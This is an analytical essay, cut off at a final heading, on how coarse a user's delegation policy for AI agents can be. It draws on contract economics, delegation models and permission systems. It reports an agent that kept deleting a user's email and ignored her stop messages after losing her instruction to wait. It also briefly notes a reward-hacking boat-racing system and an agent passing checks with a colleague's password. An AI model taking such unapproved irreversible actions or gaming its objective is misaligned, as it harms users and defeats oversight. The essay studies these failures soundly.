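# How coarse a delegation policy for AI agents can be before the agents fill its gaps wrongly

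## How people tell an agent what it may do

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by acting through tools such as email, files, a browser or a command line. A delegation policy is everything a user tells the agent beforehand about what it should do and what it may do. The policy may be one sentence in a chat window or several pages of rules. Either way, it leaves things out, and the agent has to handle them without instructions.

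In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, lost control of an agent that was working on her email. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on its owner's computer and acts on its own initiative. Krebs on Security (2026) notes that it is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life. According to Yue's account, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, she had told the agent to look at another inbox and propose messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same approach had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting email. A screenshot shows it running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list, and then to keep looping until nothing old remained. Yue told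 it from her phone at 6:01 p.m. not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 to stop. It kept deleting, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so agent programs compress the earlier part of a long session into a summary, a step developers call compaction. Yue's explanation is that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the summary no longer contained her instruction. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that she admitted to a "rookie mistake". According to VelvetShark, a website with a guide to OpenClaw's memory, she had given the instruction in chat and never saved it to a file. Afterwards the agent wrote a rule into its memory file: show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute.

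Her sentence was clear on the point that went wrong. It failed because it was only in text that the model reads, and no other part of the system enforced it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) likewise points out that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Once compaction had removed the sentence, the agent had a task with no limit on it, like an agent whose user never thought to state one.

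### Agents and tool calls

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of proposed permission systems, defines agents as systems that combine a large language model with ordinary software to call and execute external tools. How the work is divided between the model and the software determines where a user's wishes can take effect. The model only produces text. The program around it supplies the task and a list of available tools, with each tool's name, description and inputs. When the next step needs a tool, the model writes a tool call, which names one tool and fills in its inputs. For example, it might call "search" with the inputs "inbox" and "older than 15 February". The program executes the call and returns the result to the model as more text. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another call.

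Many services now offer their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, under which the agent first requests a list of tools and then calls them one by one. As Yan points out, this makes it possible to check the calls. Software between the agent and the service can inspect each call before it runs and then forward it, ask the user about it or block it. How well such a check can tell actions apart depends on how narrow each tool is. Yue's agent reached her mail through the command line, a single tool that can both search a mailbox and empty it.

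### Three carriers of a delegation policy

A user's wishes can stand in the task instruction, in standing rules or in permission settings.

| Carrier | What the user sets down | Example for a mailbox | What gives it effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | A request for one task, in ordinary language | "Clean up my inbox" | The model reads it |
| Standing rule | A verdict on a whole class of actions | Deleting mail: ask | The model reads it, or the program checks each call against it |
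| Permission setting | A baseline for actions that no rule covers | Prompt before any change | The program applies it |

A standing rule gives an action one of three verdicts. Under "allow", the agent acts without asking the user. Under "ask", the program shows the user a runtime prompt, a request to approve or refuse the one action the agent is about to take. Under "never", which many products label "deny", the action does not happen.

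Some standing rules are ordinary text. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* page advises users to write such rules into a file that the agent loads at the start of every session. Each set of orders covers what the agent may do, when it should act, what needs a person's approval and when it should stop and ask for help. The page also warns users not to assume the agent will remember verbal instructions. A rule in that file would probably have survived the compaction that removed Yue's, because the program loads the file afresh, but the model could still have failed to follow it.

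The program itself enforces other standing rules. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, users set permissions for tools or patterns of commands, and the program checks every call against them. According to Anthropic's documentation, written instructions influence what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows.

Even short rules of this kind need careful reading, because the same rules can authorise different actions in different agent products. Suppose a user allows all commands of the version-control program `git` but sets the verdict "ask" for `git push`, which sends code to a shared server. Claude Code looks for a matching "deny" rule first, then "ask", then "allow", so it prompts the user before a push. Docker's *Permissions* describes another agent product that has the same three lists but checks "allow" before "ask", so the push goes through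 without a prompt.

Permission settings determine what happens in every situation that the user's rules don't mention, and a user can choose one in a second. In Claude Code, these settings are called modes. According to Anthropic, Manual mode asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, while in auto mode a second model reviews actions in the user's place. OpenClaw's settings for commands on the user's computer range from blocking all of them, to allowing only those on a list, to running everything without a prompt.

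### One request, from instruction to action

Suppose a user connects an agent to her mailbox and types, "Clean up my inbox. Archive the newsletters and delete what I no longer need." Her standing rules allow the agent to read mail, require it to ask before deleting mail, and forbid it to send mail. Her permission setting lets the agent take any action the rules do not cover.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, would call this a coarse-grained request, which the agent may need to break down further by itself. The agent starts by searching and reading, which the rules allow, and soon has to decide which messages are newsletters. A newspaper's weekly digest clearly is one, but a bulletin from her child's school arrives through the same kind of mailing list, and she may want to keep it in her inbox. Her instructions don't cover this case, so the agent infers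 an answer, perhaps from whether she usually opens such messages. A wrong guess does little harm here, because she can find an archived message and move it back.

"What I no longer need" is harder to interpret. Old delivery notices are a safe guess, but a flight confirmation from last year may be worthless or may be the receipt for an expense claim, and the mailbox may not show which. The deletion rule returns the decision to her through a runtime prompt, but it doesn't define what counts as one deletion. If the agent has picked out 400 messages, it could produce 400 prompts, or a single prompt for the whole batch that she can hardly check. She also hasn't specified whether "delete" means moving mail to a trash folder, where she could still recover it, or removing it permanently.

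While archiving, the agent comes across unsubscribe links. Following them would fit the purpose of her request by keeping the inbox clean for longer, but she neither asked for this nor ruled it out. Some of the links send an email in her name, which her rule against sending covers. Others open a web page, which none of her rules cover. The program will let that call through, so the agent has to choose between asking her and acting on its own judgement. She would probably be glad to lose some of the subscriptions and annoyed to lose others.

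Her landlord has also sent a message and wants a reply by Friday. She wrote her rule against sending with strangers in mind, but it also blocks a one-line acknowledgement to him, which she would probably have welcomed. The agent can still prepare a draft. Her policy does not mention drafts, but an unwanted one does no harm until somebody sends it. Tomašev and colleagues use drafting an email and sending one to illustrate the difference between reversible and irreversible tasks, and they want stricter controls on irreversible ones.

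### Least privilege and failing closed

Computer security has two long-standing principles for limiting the damage when a policy is incomplete. Least privilege means giving a program only the authority its task requires. Failing closed means blocking an action when a check cannot reach a decision.

Both apply to agents with little change. Yue asked only for suggestions, so the agent needed only permission to read her mail. With that permission alone, she would have lost no messages even when her sentence was lost. Claude Code fails closed in auto mode. Anthropic explains that if the server that reviews actions gives no verdict on one, the program denies it. Yan's experimental permission software instead prompts the user when it finds no rule or cannot classify a tool with confidence.

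Least privilege works only if somebody can list what a task requires before it begins. Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that nobody can do this for agents, because agents come up with actions that no one listed in advance and can trigger too many kinds of action for anyone to list the permitted ones. The unsubscribe links are a small example. The set of tools also changes during the work. Ibrahim and Li describe an agent assigned to write tests for a new software feature, which decides to fetch a design document from a shared drive, opens it with a PDF reader, and later hands the code to a second agent that submits it to a repository. The drive and the repository have separate permission systems. New tools may also come from independent developers, and Yan notes that no central authority verifies whether a tool's name and description fully describe its effects.

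Yue's task would have run into a similar problem. She wanted suggestions first and deletions only after she approved them. Read-only access would have protected her until she approved the plan, but would then have prevented the agent from carrying it out, so somebody would have had to widen the agent's authority partway through the task.

If a policy fails closed, the agent stops at every action that no rule covers. When actions are open-ended, many match no rule, so the agent gets little done. In recent versions of Claude Code, unattended runs start in Manual mode unless the user chooses another mode. No one is there to answer a prompt, so the program denies every call that needs approval unless the user has arranged for that approval beforehand.

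Ibrahim and Li propose limiting what an agent can reach, since its possible actions are too many to list. For example, it may edit proposals but not budgets. Such a limit is short and easy to read, and it can reuse an organisation's existing access rules. It helps less inside a mailbox, where messages the agent should archive are in the same folder as messages it should leave alone.

### What more rules and more prompts cost

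A user could respond by writing more detailed instructions. OpenClaw's sample orders for a single weekly status report have four headings, five steps and three prohibitions, and they define an unusual figure as one more than two standard deviations from the norm. The project's example for sorting a daily inbox has no such definition and ends with "Escalate unknowns", which leaves the agent to judge what is unknown.

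Rules that a program can enforce have to be longer still, because they must cover every form an action can take. Anthropic gives the example of a rule meant to let the download program `curl` reach only the code-hosting site GitHub. The rule fails to match if an option comes before the address, or if the address begins with "https" where the rule has "http". A rule against `git push` misses the same command written as `git -C . push`. In the mailbox, five kinds of action, ten kinds of sender and three ages of message make 150 combinations, even before considering what the messages contain, and each combination might need its own decision.

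The user could instead keep the rules short and have the agent ask about anything they don't cover. The user would then have to make decisions while the agent runs that a longer policy would have settled in advance, and Michael and Roesner note that people overwhelmed by prompts often grant more than they should.

A policy short enough to write and read leaves gaps, which are situations where the text and its context do not settle what the user wants. If the agent asked about every gap, the user would run out of attention and the answers would become less useful. Users will therefore give one verdict to many situations that they would treat differently if they saw them one at a time. The question is how broadly they can group situations before the agent fills the gaps wrongly.

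## What makes a policy coarse, and what coarseness costs

A policy is coarse if it gives one verdict to situations that the user would want treated differently. To measure this, it helps to picture the policy as dividing everything the agent may come across into cells. A cell might be "messages to people I have never written to", and every situation in it gets the same verdict: allow, ask or never. The policy is in error wherever its verdict differs from the one the user would have given if she had looked at the situation herself. Some situations come up daily and others once a year, so the error of a whole policy is a weighted share:

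error = sum over all situations s of p(s) × m(s)

Here p(s) is the share of the agent's situations that are of kind s, and m(s) is 1 if the policy's verdict on s differs from the user's and 0 if they agree. Under "ask", the user's answer at the runtime prompt counts as the verdict, and it can also be wrong if she approves without reading.

Suppose an agent sends 100 messages a month and the user would refuse 5 of them. A policy with one cell has an error of 5% if the verdict is "allow" and 95% if it is "never". Dividing the messages by recipient shows that she would refuse 1 of the 90 replies in existing threads and 4 of the 10 messages to new recipients. Almost all the replies are acceptable, so any further rule about them can prevent at most one bad message a month. Neither "allow" nor "never" suits the messages to new recipients, because allowing them all sends 4 bad messages and forbidding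 them all blocks 6 good ones. She can set the verdict for these to "ask", or look for a feature that separates the 4 from the 6, such as whether the message quotes a price.

The same policy can be coarse for one user and exact for another. A user who cares about all 150 combinations of action, sender and age in her mailbox needs a cell for each, while a user who cares only about the sender needs ten cells.

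Coarseness is also different from a gap. *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2002) makes a similar distinction for contracts, which it models as incomplete because describing things is costly. A contract leaves discretion if it doesn't specify the parties' behaviour in enough detail, and it is rigid if their obligations don't vary enough with circumstances. "Delete what I no longer need" leaves discretion, while "Never send mail" is rigid because it treats a one-line reply to a landlord like a message to a stranger. A user who adds rules to close gaps can easily make the policy more rigid.

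### Short policies that draw fine distinctions

Length is a poor guide to coarseness. An assistant who has worked for someone for ten years could follow the instruction "Use good judgement" and sort her mail almost as she would, but a temporary worker would get much of it wrong. The instruction leaves readers to decide which cases to treat differently, and they rely on shared background to do that. A long policy can also be coarse. For example, forty rules that each block one named company still treat all other recipients alike.

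The error therefore depends on both the policy and the model that applies it. If a user moves her rules to a different model, the error can change even if the wording stays the same.

Louis Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) makes a related distinction between how finely a legal command separates kinds of behaviour and when somebody supplies that detail. Lawmakers can supply it in advance, which makes the command a rule, or leave it to a court afterwards, which makes it a standard. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard. Either can be fine or coarse. A speed limit may vary with the weather and the type of vehicle, and a judge applying the ban may treat every driver above a certain speed the same.

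### The total cost of a policy

Finer distinctions reduce errors, but somebody has to make them. The total cost of a policy has three parts:

total cost = reading and writing the rules + answering prompts + harm from wrong actions

This example uses invented figures. The agent sends the 100 messages a month described above. A wrong message takes the user 60 minutes to fix, and a prompt takes her 15 seconds to answer. She tries three policies: allow everything, ask about everything, or allow replies in existing threads and ask about new recipients. The last policy also takes her 5 minutes a month to maintain. When she is attentive, she catches 60% of the bad messages she is asked about. The table also shows what happens if 100 prompts a month make her less attentive and she catches only 15%.

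| Policy | Bad messages sent | Harm (minutes) | Prompts (minutes) | Rule (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all | 5 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Ask about all, 60% caught | 2 | 120 | 25 | 0 | 145 |
| Ask about all, 15% caught | 4.25 | 255 | 25 | 0 | 280 |
| Allow replies, ask about new recipients, 60% caught | 2.6 | 156 | 2.5 | 5 | 163.5 |

If the user stays attentive, asking about everything is the best policy. The extra rule saves 22.5 minutes of prompts, but it lets one more kind of mistake through and needs upkeep, for a net loss of 18.5 minutes. If the prompts tire her, the same rule saves 116.5 minutes, mostly because she now properly reads the ten messages she is still asked about. The two policies break even when she catches about 54% of mistakes under constant prompting. The choice therefore depends heavily on her catch rate, which few users know about themselves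 and which experiments on approval prompts have begun to measure.

The example assumes that she never refuses a good message and that nothing is lost while the agent waits for her. It also leaves out the option of not delegating. If each message takes three minutes to write, she could write all 100 herself in 300 minutes, and an agent with permission to send anything would save her nothing. Tomašev and colleagues make the same comparison using transaction cost economics, which studies the overhead of getting work done by others. They suggest that for high-consequence tasks, rigorous monitoring may cost so much that a human delegate is cheaper.

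### When another rule is worth adding

The same sum gives a test for any single rule. A new rule changes the outcome only in the situations it covers. Suppose these come up f times a month, the policy now gets a share e₁ of them wrong, the new rule would bring that share down to e₂, and each error costs h minutes. The monthly harm falls from f × e₁ × h to f × e₂ × h. The rule lowers the total only if the difference is larger than what the rule costs:

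frequency × reduction in error × harm per error > cost of the rule

The time a rule takes includes answering any prompts it adds, minus the time saved on any prompts it removes. Take the user who allows everything and is considering a rule that the agent must ask before messaging new recipients. There are 10 such messages a month, and the rule would reduce the share that goes wrong from 40% to 16%. At 60 minutes per wrong message, that saves 10 × 0.24 × 60, or 144 minutes. The rule takes 7.5 minutes, 5 for the rule itself and 2.5 for the prompts, so it is clearly worth having.

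Rules for rare situations usually fail the test. If a situation comes up once a year, the agent gets it wrong half the time and a mistake loses an hour, a perfect rule saves 30 minutes a year. That is 2.5 minutes a month, less than the 5 minutes of monthly upkeep. But if a mistake loses ten hours, the rule saves 25 minutes a month and passes easily. A short policy should therefore use its few rules for situations that happen often and those where a mistake would lose a lot of time, and leave the rest coarse.

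The test treats a rule's cost as known. In *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship*, Battigalli and Maggi (2008) make the cost of writing a contract proportional to its detail. They also compare contingent contracts, which provide in advance for different circumstances, with spot contracts, which the parties write as circumstances arise. A standing rule resembles a contingent contract, and a runtime prompt resembles a spot contract.

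The effort of writing a policy probably rises faster than its level of detail, because some distinctions are hard to put into words at all. For example, a user may recognise an awkward message immediately but be unable to say what makes it awkward. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reviews research in which people differed substantially in their ability to state their preferences, and these differences affected the results when AI agents made the decisions. The problem may grow with the number of dimensions in a decision.

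### Rules, standards and frequency

Lawmakers have long faced the same choice. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two forms. Rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers must investigate and settle the matter beforehand. Standards cost more to use, because each person must work out what they require and a court must do so again in each case. Since a rule is created once but a standard must be interpreted every time it is used, rules suit frequent conduct and standards suit conduct that is rare or varied.

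If a user needs 30 minutes to write down how the agent should handle her expense claims, and two minutes to decide each claim it brings to her, writing the rule takes as long as deciding 15 claims. If she files four claims a year, she needs almost four years to recover that time, and by then the company may have changed its expense policy.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with a command if they can easily find out its content beforehand than if a court will fill it in later. An agent can read a rule with almost no effort, so this favours rules over "use good judgement" wherever the agent's judgement is in doubt. The advantage comes from having the content early, and the content need not be detailed. Kaplow observes that complaints about rules being overinclusive (covering cases they shouldn't) or underinclusive (missing cases they should cover) often confuse when a command's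 content is set with how detailed it is. A simple rule fits badly compared with a standard that somebody applies with care, but a more complex rule might fit just as well.

A legislature can justify the effort of writing a detailed rule because the rule applies to everyone it governs. A mailbox owner's policy applies only to her own 100 messages, so on Kaplow's reasoning it should be much coarser than a statute. A company that writes defaults for millions of users is closer to the legislature's position, although it knows less about what any one of them wants.

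### Discretion and shared interests

Kaplow's analysis concerns the costs of information. Economists who study delegation also consider that the person who acts may want something different from the person who delegates. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) describes the standard problem as one in which a principal decides how much discretion to give an agent who knows more about the situation but is biased. In economics, an agent is anyone who acts for someone else. Bengt Holmström's 1977 work gave the problem its usual form, in which the principal names a set of permitted decisions and the agent chooses freely among them. A larger set makes more use of what the agent knows but also gives the bias more effect.

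A textbook case shows how to balance an agent's knowledge against its bias. An AI agent books hotels for a user. The right price for a trip is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 400 dollars a night, and only the agent can tell what it is. The agent tends to spend 40 dollars more than the user would like, and her loss grows with the square of the difference between the right price and the price paid. Her best policy is to cap the price at 360 dollars and let the agent choose freely below that. In general, the best cap is 400 dollars minus the agent's bias, the amount it tends to overspend, so a bias of 100 dollars calls for a cap of 300. Once the bias reaches 200 dollars, giving the agent discretion no longer helps, and the user does best by fixing the price at 200 dollars for every trip.

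So discretion grows as interests align, and here the best policy is one short rule. It produces the wrong spending on almost every trip, since the agent overspends a little on the cheap ones and the cap is too tight for the most expensive ones. A separate cap for each city would work better, but is worth writing only if she travels often enough. The link between alignment and discretion has exceptions. If the agent has to put effort into getting information, a principal can do better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one, because the bias gives the agent a reason to make that effort.

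Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, ask what authority is worth to someone who has too little time to use it. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which goes to whoever has the information. In their model, the principal learns about the available projects with probability E and the agent with probability e. To the principal, her own preferred project is worth B and the agent's is worth αB, where α measures how closely their interests agree and equals 1 when they agree completely. A principal who has formal authority but hasn't learned anything approves whatever the agent proposes, because she would probably choose something worse on her own.

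From their payoffs one can work out what the right to decide is worth to the principal, with both sides' efforts held fixed:

value of keeping formal authority = E × e × (1 − α) × B

The product e(1 − α)E is zero if the principal never looks or if the interests agree completely. The user in the message example roughly fits this model. Her agent always has a proposal (e = 1), she agrees with 95% of them (α = 0.95), and when attentive she catches 60% of the bad ones (E = 0.6). The product is 3%, so her approval stops three bad messages in a hundred. At a catch rate of 15%, every message still goes through her for approval, but she stops fewer than one in a hundred.

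Aghion and Tirole also show that the principal rationally checks less when her interests are closer to the agent's or when the agent works harder. Some inattention is therefore sensible when the agent is usually right. Suppose the agent in the message example improved until the user would refuse only 5 messages in 1,000. She would then lose 30 minutes a month if the policy allowed everything, and 37 if the agent asked about everything, even if she caught 60% of the messages she would refuse. A policy that was once too loose may therefore become too strict as the agent improves.

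They advise the principal to delegate decisions that matter little to her or on which she can trust the agent. They also describe contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can reverse the decision afterwards. Reversing a decision has drawbacks of its own, so she does it only when letting the decision stand would be worse. This suits archiving, which a user can undo in seconds, but not sending a message, which can't be undone.

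Other parts of the model apply less well to AI agents. Aghion and Tirole emphasise initiative, because a subordinate whose boss cannot overrule him works harder to find good projects. An AI agent presumably doesn't need this encouragement. But the gap between formal and real authority may be wider with AI. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that support managers' decisions, and points out that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still sign everything off. An agent that asks a person to approve a batch of 400 deletions can acquire it in much the same way.

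These models assume that the principal knows how biased the agent is. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), the designer doesn't know whether an AI wants to help or to do harm, and limits the risk by choosing how much information and discretion to give it. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) treat both the agent's values and its competence as uncertain. They find that delegating every kind of decision is rational only if the principal believes the agent's values are almost perfectly aligned with her own, but delegating a limited class of decisions can be rational even with moderate misalignment, if the agent is accurate enough or can do things she can't.

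Their example is a bet on rain. The principal thinks rain and no rain equally likely. She knows the agent will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%, and she believes it is so underconfident that rain is certain if it says 60% and impossible if it says 40%. She should let the agent decide any bet on rain, at any price, even though she would disagree with some of its choices. If a ticket that pays a dollar for rain costs 90 cents and the agent's estimate is 60%, the agent will decline, while she would buy if she learned its estimate. Delegating still does at least as well as deciding alone, because alone she wouldn't know the agent's estimate.

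The more a single cell of the policy covers, the better aligned the agent has to be. One "allow" for a whole mailbox comes close to delegating everything, so it requires a great deal of the agent, while an "allow" limited to replies requires only that the agent be good at replies.

### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have long accepted that contracts leave things out. An ideal contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that nobody can normally write such a contract, and that the same is true of a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system found it could score more by circling the targets than by finishing the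 race. They regard such mismatches as routine and largely unavoidable.

The reasons contracts are incomplete also apply to rules for a mailbox. A user may not think of a school bulletin that looks like a newsletter, or may think of it and decide that it isn't worth a rule. She may want to protect "anything that looks important" but have no way to write this as a rule that a program can check. Some incompleteness is deliberate. Parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate when they know more, or leave a question to a third party who will have better information later. Similarly, a user may give the agent two rules, planning to revise them after seeing a week of results.

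People manage with incomplete contracts because they read them against a shared background. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday for 200 dollars. Neither party intends the buyer to pay for rotten peas or the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, although the text includes neither exception. Culture and law supply these implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can connect an incomplete instruction with the same background. The instruction "use good judgement" depends on this ability.

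They also note that a human agent arrives with his own interests, whereas a designer chooses an AI's goals, so in principle the designer and the AI cooperate. The conflict returns as soon as the stated reward departs from what the designer wants, because the AI then earns that reward at the designer's expense.

### When leaving something out is arbitrarily costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how much value can be lost when an agent's objective mentions only some of the attributes of the world that the user cares about. In one example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and limited attention caps the sum of their squares at 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, a total of 20. If the objective mentions only revenue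 and engagement quality, the system maximizes that objective with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of about 14.

In this small example the loss stops there. Their main theorem gives conditions under which it has no limit:

- The objective stays fixed and leaves out at least one attribute that the user cares about.
- The agent keeps raising its objective towards the highest value the world allows.
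- The user always prefers more of every attribute, and more of any attribute uses up more of a shared, limited resource.
- For any level of value, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one attribute that the objective leaves out can fall far enough.

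Under these conditions, the agent eventually brings the user down to or below any level of value one names. Among all the states that are at least as good for the user as that level, one scores highest on the agent's objective. From that state, the agent can still score higher by lowering an attribute that its objective ignores and using the freed resource to raise one that it counts. Its best states therefore lie outside the acceptable set, and an agent that optimises fully must leave that set. The compactness condition holds if the attributes have diminishing returns, their effects simply add up, and each one always uses at least some minimum of the resource.

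Mistakes other than omission can also have such consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a step towards the goal can lead a system to stay at that step and never reach the goal. An agent rewarded for emptying an inbox could make this error if the user wanted to find her important mail sooner.

### Agents that interpret instructions

Unlike the agent in the theorem, a language-model agent told to "clean up my inbox" interprets the instruction using everything it learned in training, including that people want to keep receipts, so an attribute missing from the text may still affect what it does. The user can also change the instruction at any time. But this protection depends on the agent's interpretation staying intact. Once Yue's agent had lost her instruction to wait, it behaved much like a system with a fixed and incomplete objective.

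It is also doubtful that agents fully optimise an objective. Most work through a task and stop when the model writes a final answer. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that developers usually end training early and deploy the model with its parameters frozen, so the deployed system doesn't explicitly optimise an objective. Some researchers worry that it may still behave as if it did, and it remains unclear under what conditions a frozen system is safe.

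Only some tasks involve the shared resource. Archiving newsletters doesn't affect the rest of the mailbox. But finding the cheapest flight means trading off price against comfort and arrival time, and making a program's tests pass means trading off speed against code quality. Omissions should be more dangerous in tasks like the last two, where the agent can make progress on what the user mentioned by sacrificing something she didn't mention.

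The user has most control over how far the unmentioned attributes can fall. Read-only access and a recoverable trash folder both limit the fall, however the agent interprets her instruction. The theorem doesn't apply if the attributes can't fall far enough.

The theorem thus suggests that short instructions are most risky when an agent pursues a measurable target in a long unattended run, with broad permissions and something valuable it can trade away. It gives no reason to expect disaster from every short instruction.

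Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is for the agent to leave every unmentioned attribute as it was, so that gains on the stated objective are real gains for the user. They admit that this is hard to arrange because the set of unmentioned attributes is large and unknown. The second is for the user to update the objective at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that matter most to her at that point. This produces steady improvement if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the user to react, unlike Yue's agent, which changed her inbox faster than she could stop it.

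Marklund and colleagues ask how many bits about the designer's wishes a fixed objective must contain for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. Their lower bound is the product of two factors. The first grows with the difficulty of picking out a safe outcome. The second is one divided by the chance that the agent can bring about a given outcome. This factor appears because an objective is useless if the agent cannot attain any of the outcomes it allows, so the designer must provide for alternatives. One of their results groups outcomes of equal value into cells, a division like the one that defines coarseness here, and uses the chance of reaching a cell in place of the chance of reaching a single outcome.

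As an illustration, if the lowest acceptable value is 0.5 and the benchmark for an agent pursuing an arbitrary objective is 0.01, the factor for safety is about 2.3 bits. If the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching any given cell, the objective needs at least 2,300 bits, roughly the size of a short paragraph. If the chance is one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, roughly the size of a short novel. Marklund and colleagues think the number of alternatives for a coding agent could run into the millions or billions.

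No user will write that much, but she may not have to. The bound counts all the information that shapes the objective, and a language model gets most of its information about human wishes from training. An agent can learn from training what people generally want, but not which of two reasonable preferences this particular user holds, so her instructions are most useful for settling that. The bound also assumes that the value of one cell reveals nothing about the value of another, which is pessimistic for a model that has learned from human writing. If an agent can infer from one protected receipt that the user wants to keep the others, she needs to write fewer rules.

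## What counts as filling a gap wrongly

When an agent meets a situation that its instructions don't settle, it has to do something, even if it only stops. People who say it chose wrongly may mean that it contradicted the user's words, did something she would have refused, used power she never gave it, or left her wishing it had asked. Often all of these are true at once. When they aren't, the same action can succeed by one standard and fail by another, so any claim about how coarse a policy can be depends on which standard is used.

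### Where gaps come from

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts the information an instruction can lack into four kinds. "Write the summary" leaves the goal open, because the agent doesn't know whom the summary is for or how long it should be. "Book a reasonable flight" lacks a constraint, the budget. "Use the latest dataset" doesn't identify the input. "Send the report to the team" assumes context, such as which team the user means and whether she wants email or chat.

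Other instructions have several readings. "Clean up my inbox" may mean archiving old mail or deleting it. Whether this leaves a gap depends on what else the agent knows. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) separates ambiguity, a property of language, from underspecification, which arises when the words and their context don't determine what the user wants. "Cancel my job" is clear if the user has one job running, but leaves a gap if three are running.

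Instructions can also contradict each other. Suppose a user's standing rule forbids the agent to send mail, and she later types, "Tell my landlord I'll pay on Friday." She may be making an exception, or she may have forgotten the rule. If the program enforces the rule, it blocks the message even if she meant to make an exception. If the model only reads the rule alongside her request, it has to infer which she would put first. Writing more rules can make this worse, since each new rule may conflict with an old one. Pu and colleagues leave conflicting instructions and multiple readings out of their experiments, so their results concern only missing information.

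### Sorting gaps by running agents

It is hard to tell from a request's wording how much a gap will matter, because an agent may find the missing detail in a folder or guess it correctly. Pu and colleagues therefore take tasks that agents already do reasonably well, remove some information, and run agents on the shortened versions.

A language model first splits the full instruction into small pieces of information. It scores each piece for criticality (whether the task fails if the agent uses a wrong value) and guessability (whether the agent could recover the value by itself). Both scores can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and together they determine which pieces are most worth removing:

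priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The name of an output file has a priority of 1, because the task fails without it and nobody could guess it. An input file that the task needs just as much has a priority of 0.5 if the agent could find it by listing a folder.

The model then shortens the request, usually by deleting one or two pieces. In one payroll task, the original request is to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a salary file. The shortened version names the same files and output columns but omits the calculation.

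Finally, agents attempt the shortened task several times. The researchers compare the runs by checkpoints, which are partial results that the benchmark tests for. What matters is whether any run succeeded and whether all runs ended in the same state. For a task with two checkpoints, three runs might go like this:

| Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reached | Both reached | Both reached | Benign: agents succeed anyway |
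| Both reached | Only the first | Both reached | Divergent: results vary between runs |
| Only the first | Neither | Only the first | Outcome-critical: agents always fail |
| Only the first | Only the first | Only the first | Possibly a new task |

If every run fails in the same way, the agents may have done a different task correctly. For example, removing the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a valid request for all users. The model that shortened the tasks also checks for such cases, and the researchers discard them.

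The researchers produced 233 shortened versions of 13 office tasks, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. Everyday gaps are probably less harmful, because the method targets details that are important and hard to guess. When the researchers replaced details with vague phrases instead of deleting them, outcome-critical cases rose to 173 and benign ones fell to 5. They observed that a phrase such as "an appropriate color" often led agents to a confident wrong assumption, while a deletion could make them notice that something was missing. A user who can't be precise may therefore do better to leave a detail out than to describe it vaguely.

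The class of a gap also depends on the agent. In a set of tool-use tasks, five models from late 2025 solved 90% to 100% of the benign cases, 53% to 77% of the divergent ones and only 8% to 14% of the outcome-critical ones. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. In a set of code repairs, GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical cases, but three other models solved 26% to 45%. Newer models would presumably move more gaps into the benign class. Chance also affects the classification. An agent that succeeds one time in five will fail three runs in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so a divergent gap can look outcome-critical.

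All three classes measure success by the checks written for the original task. In one spreadsheet task, the full instruction specifies sky-blue header cells, while the shortened one specifies only a change of colour. An agent that chooses green follows the shortened instruction but fails the check. An agent could also pass every check by a route the user would have refused, such as logging in with a colleague's password. So the classes show whether missing information affected the result, but not whether the agent had permission for what it did.

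### Four standards for a wrong choice

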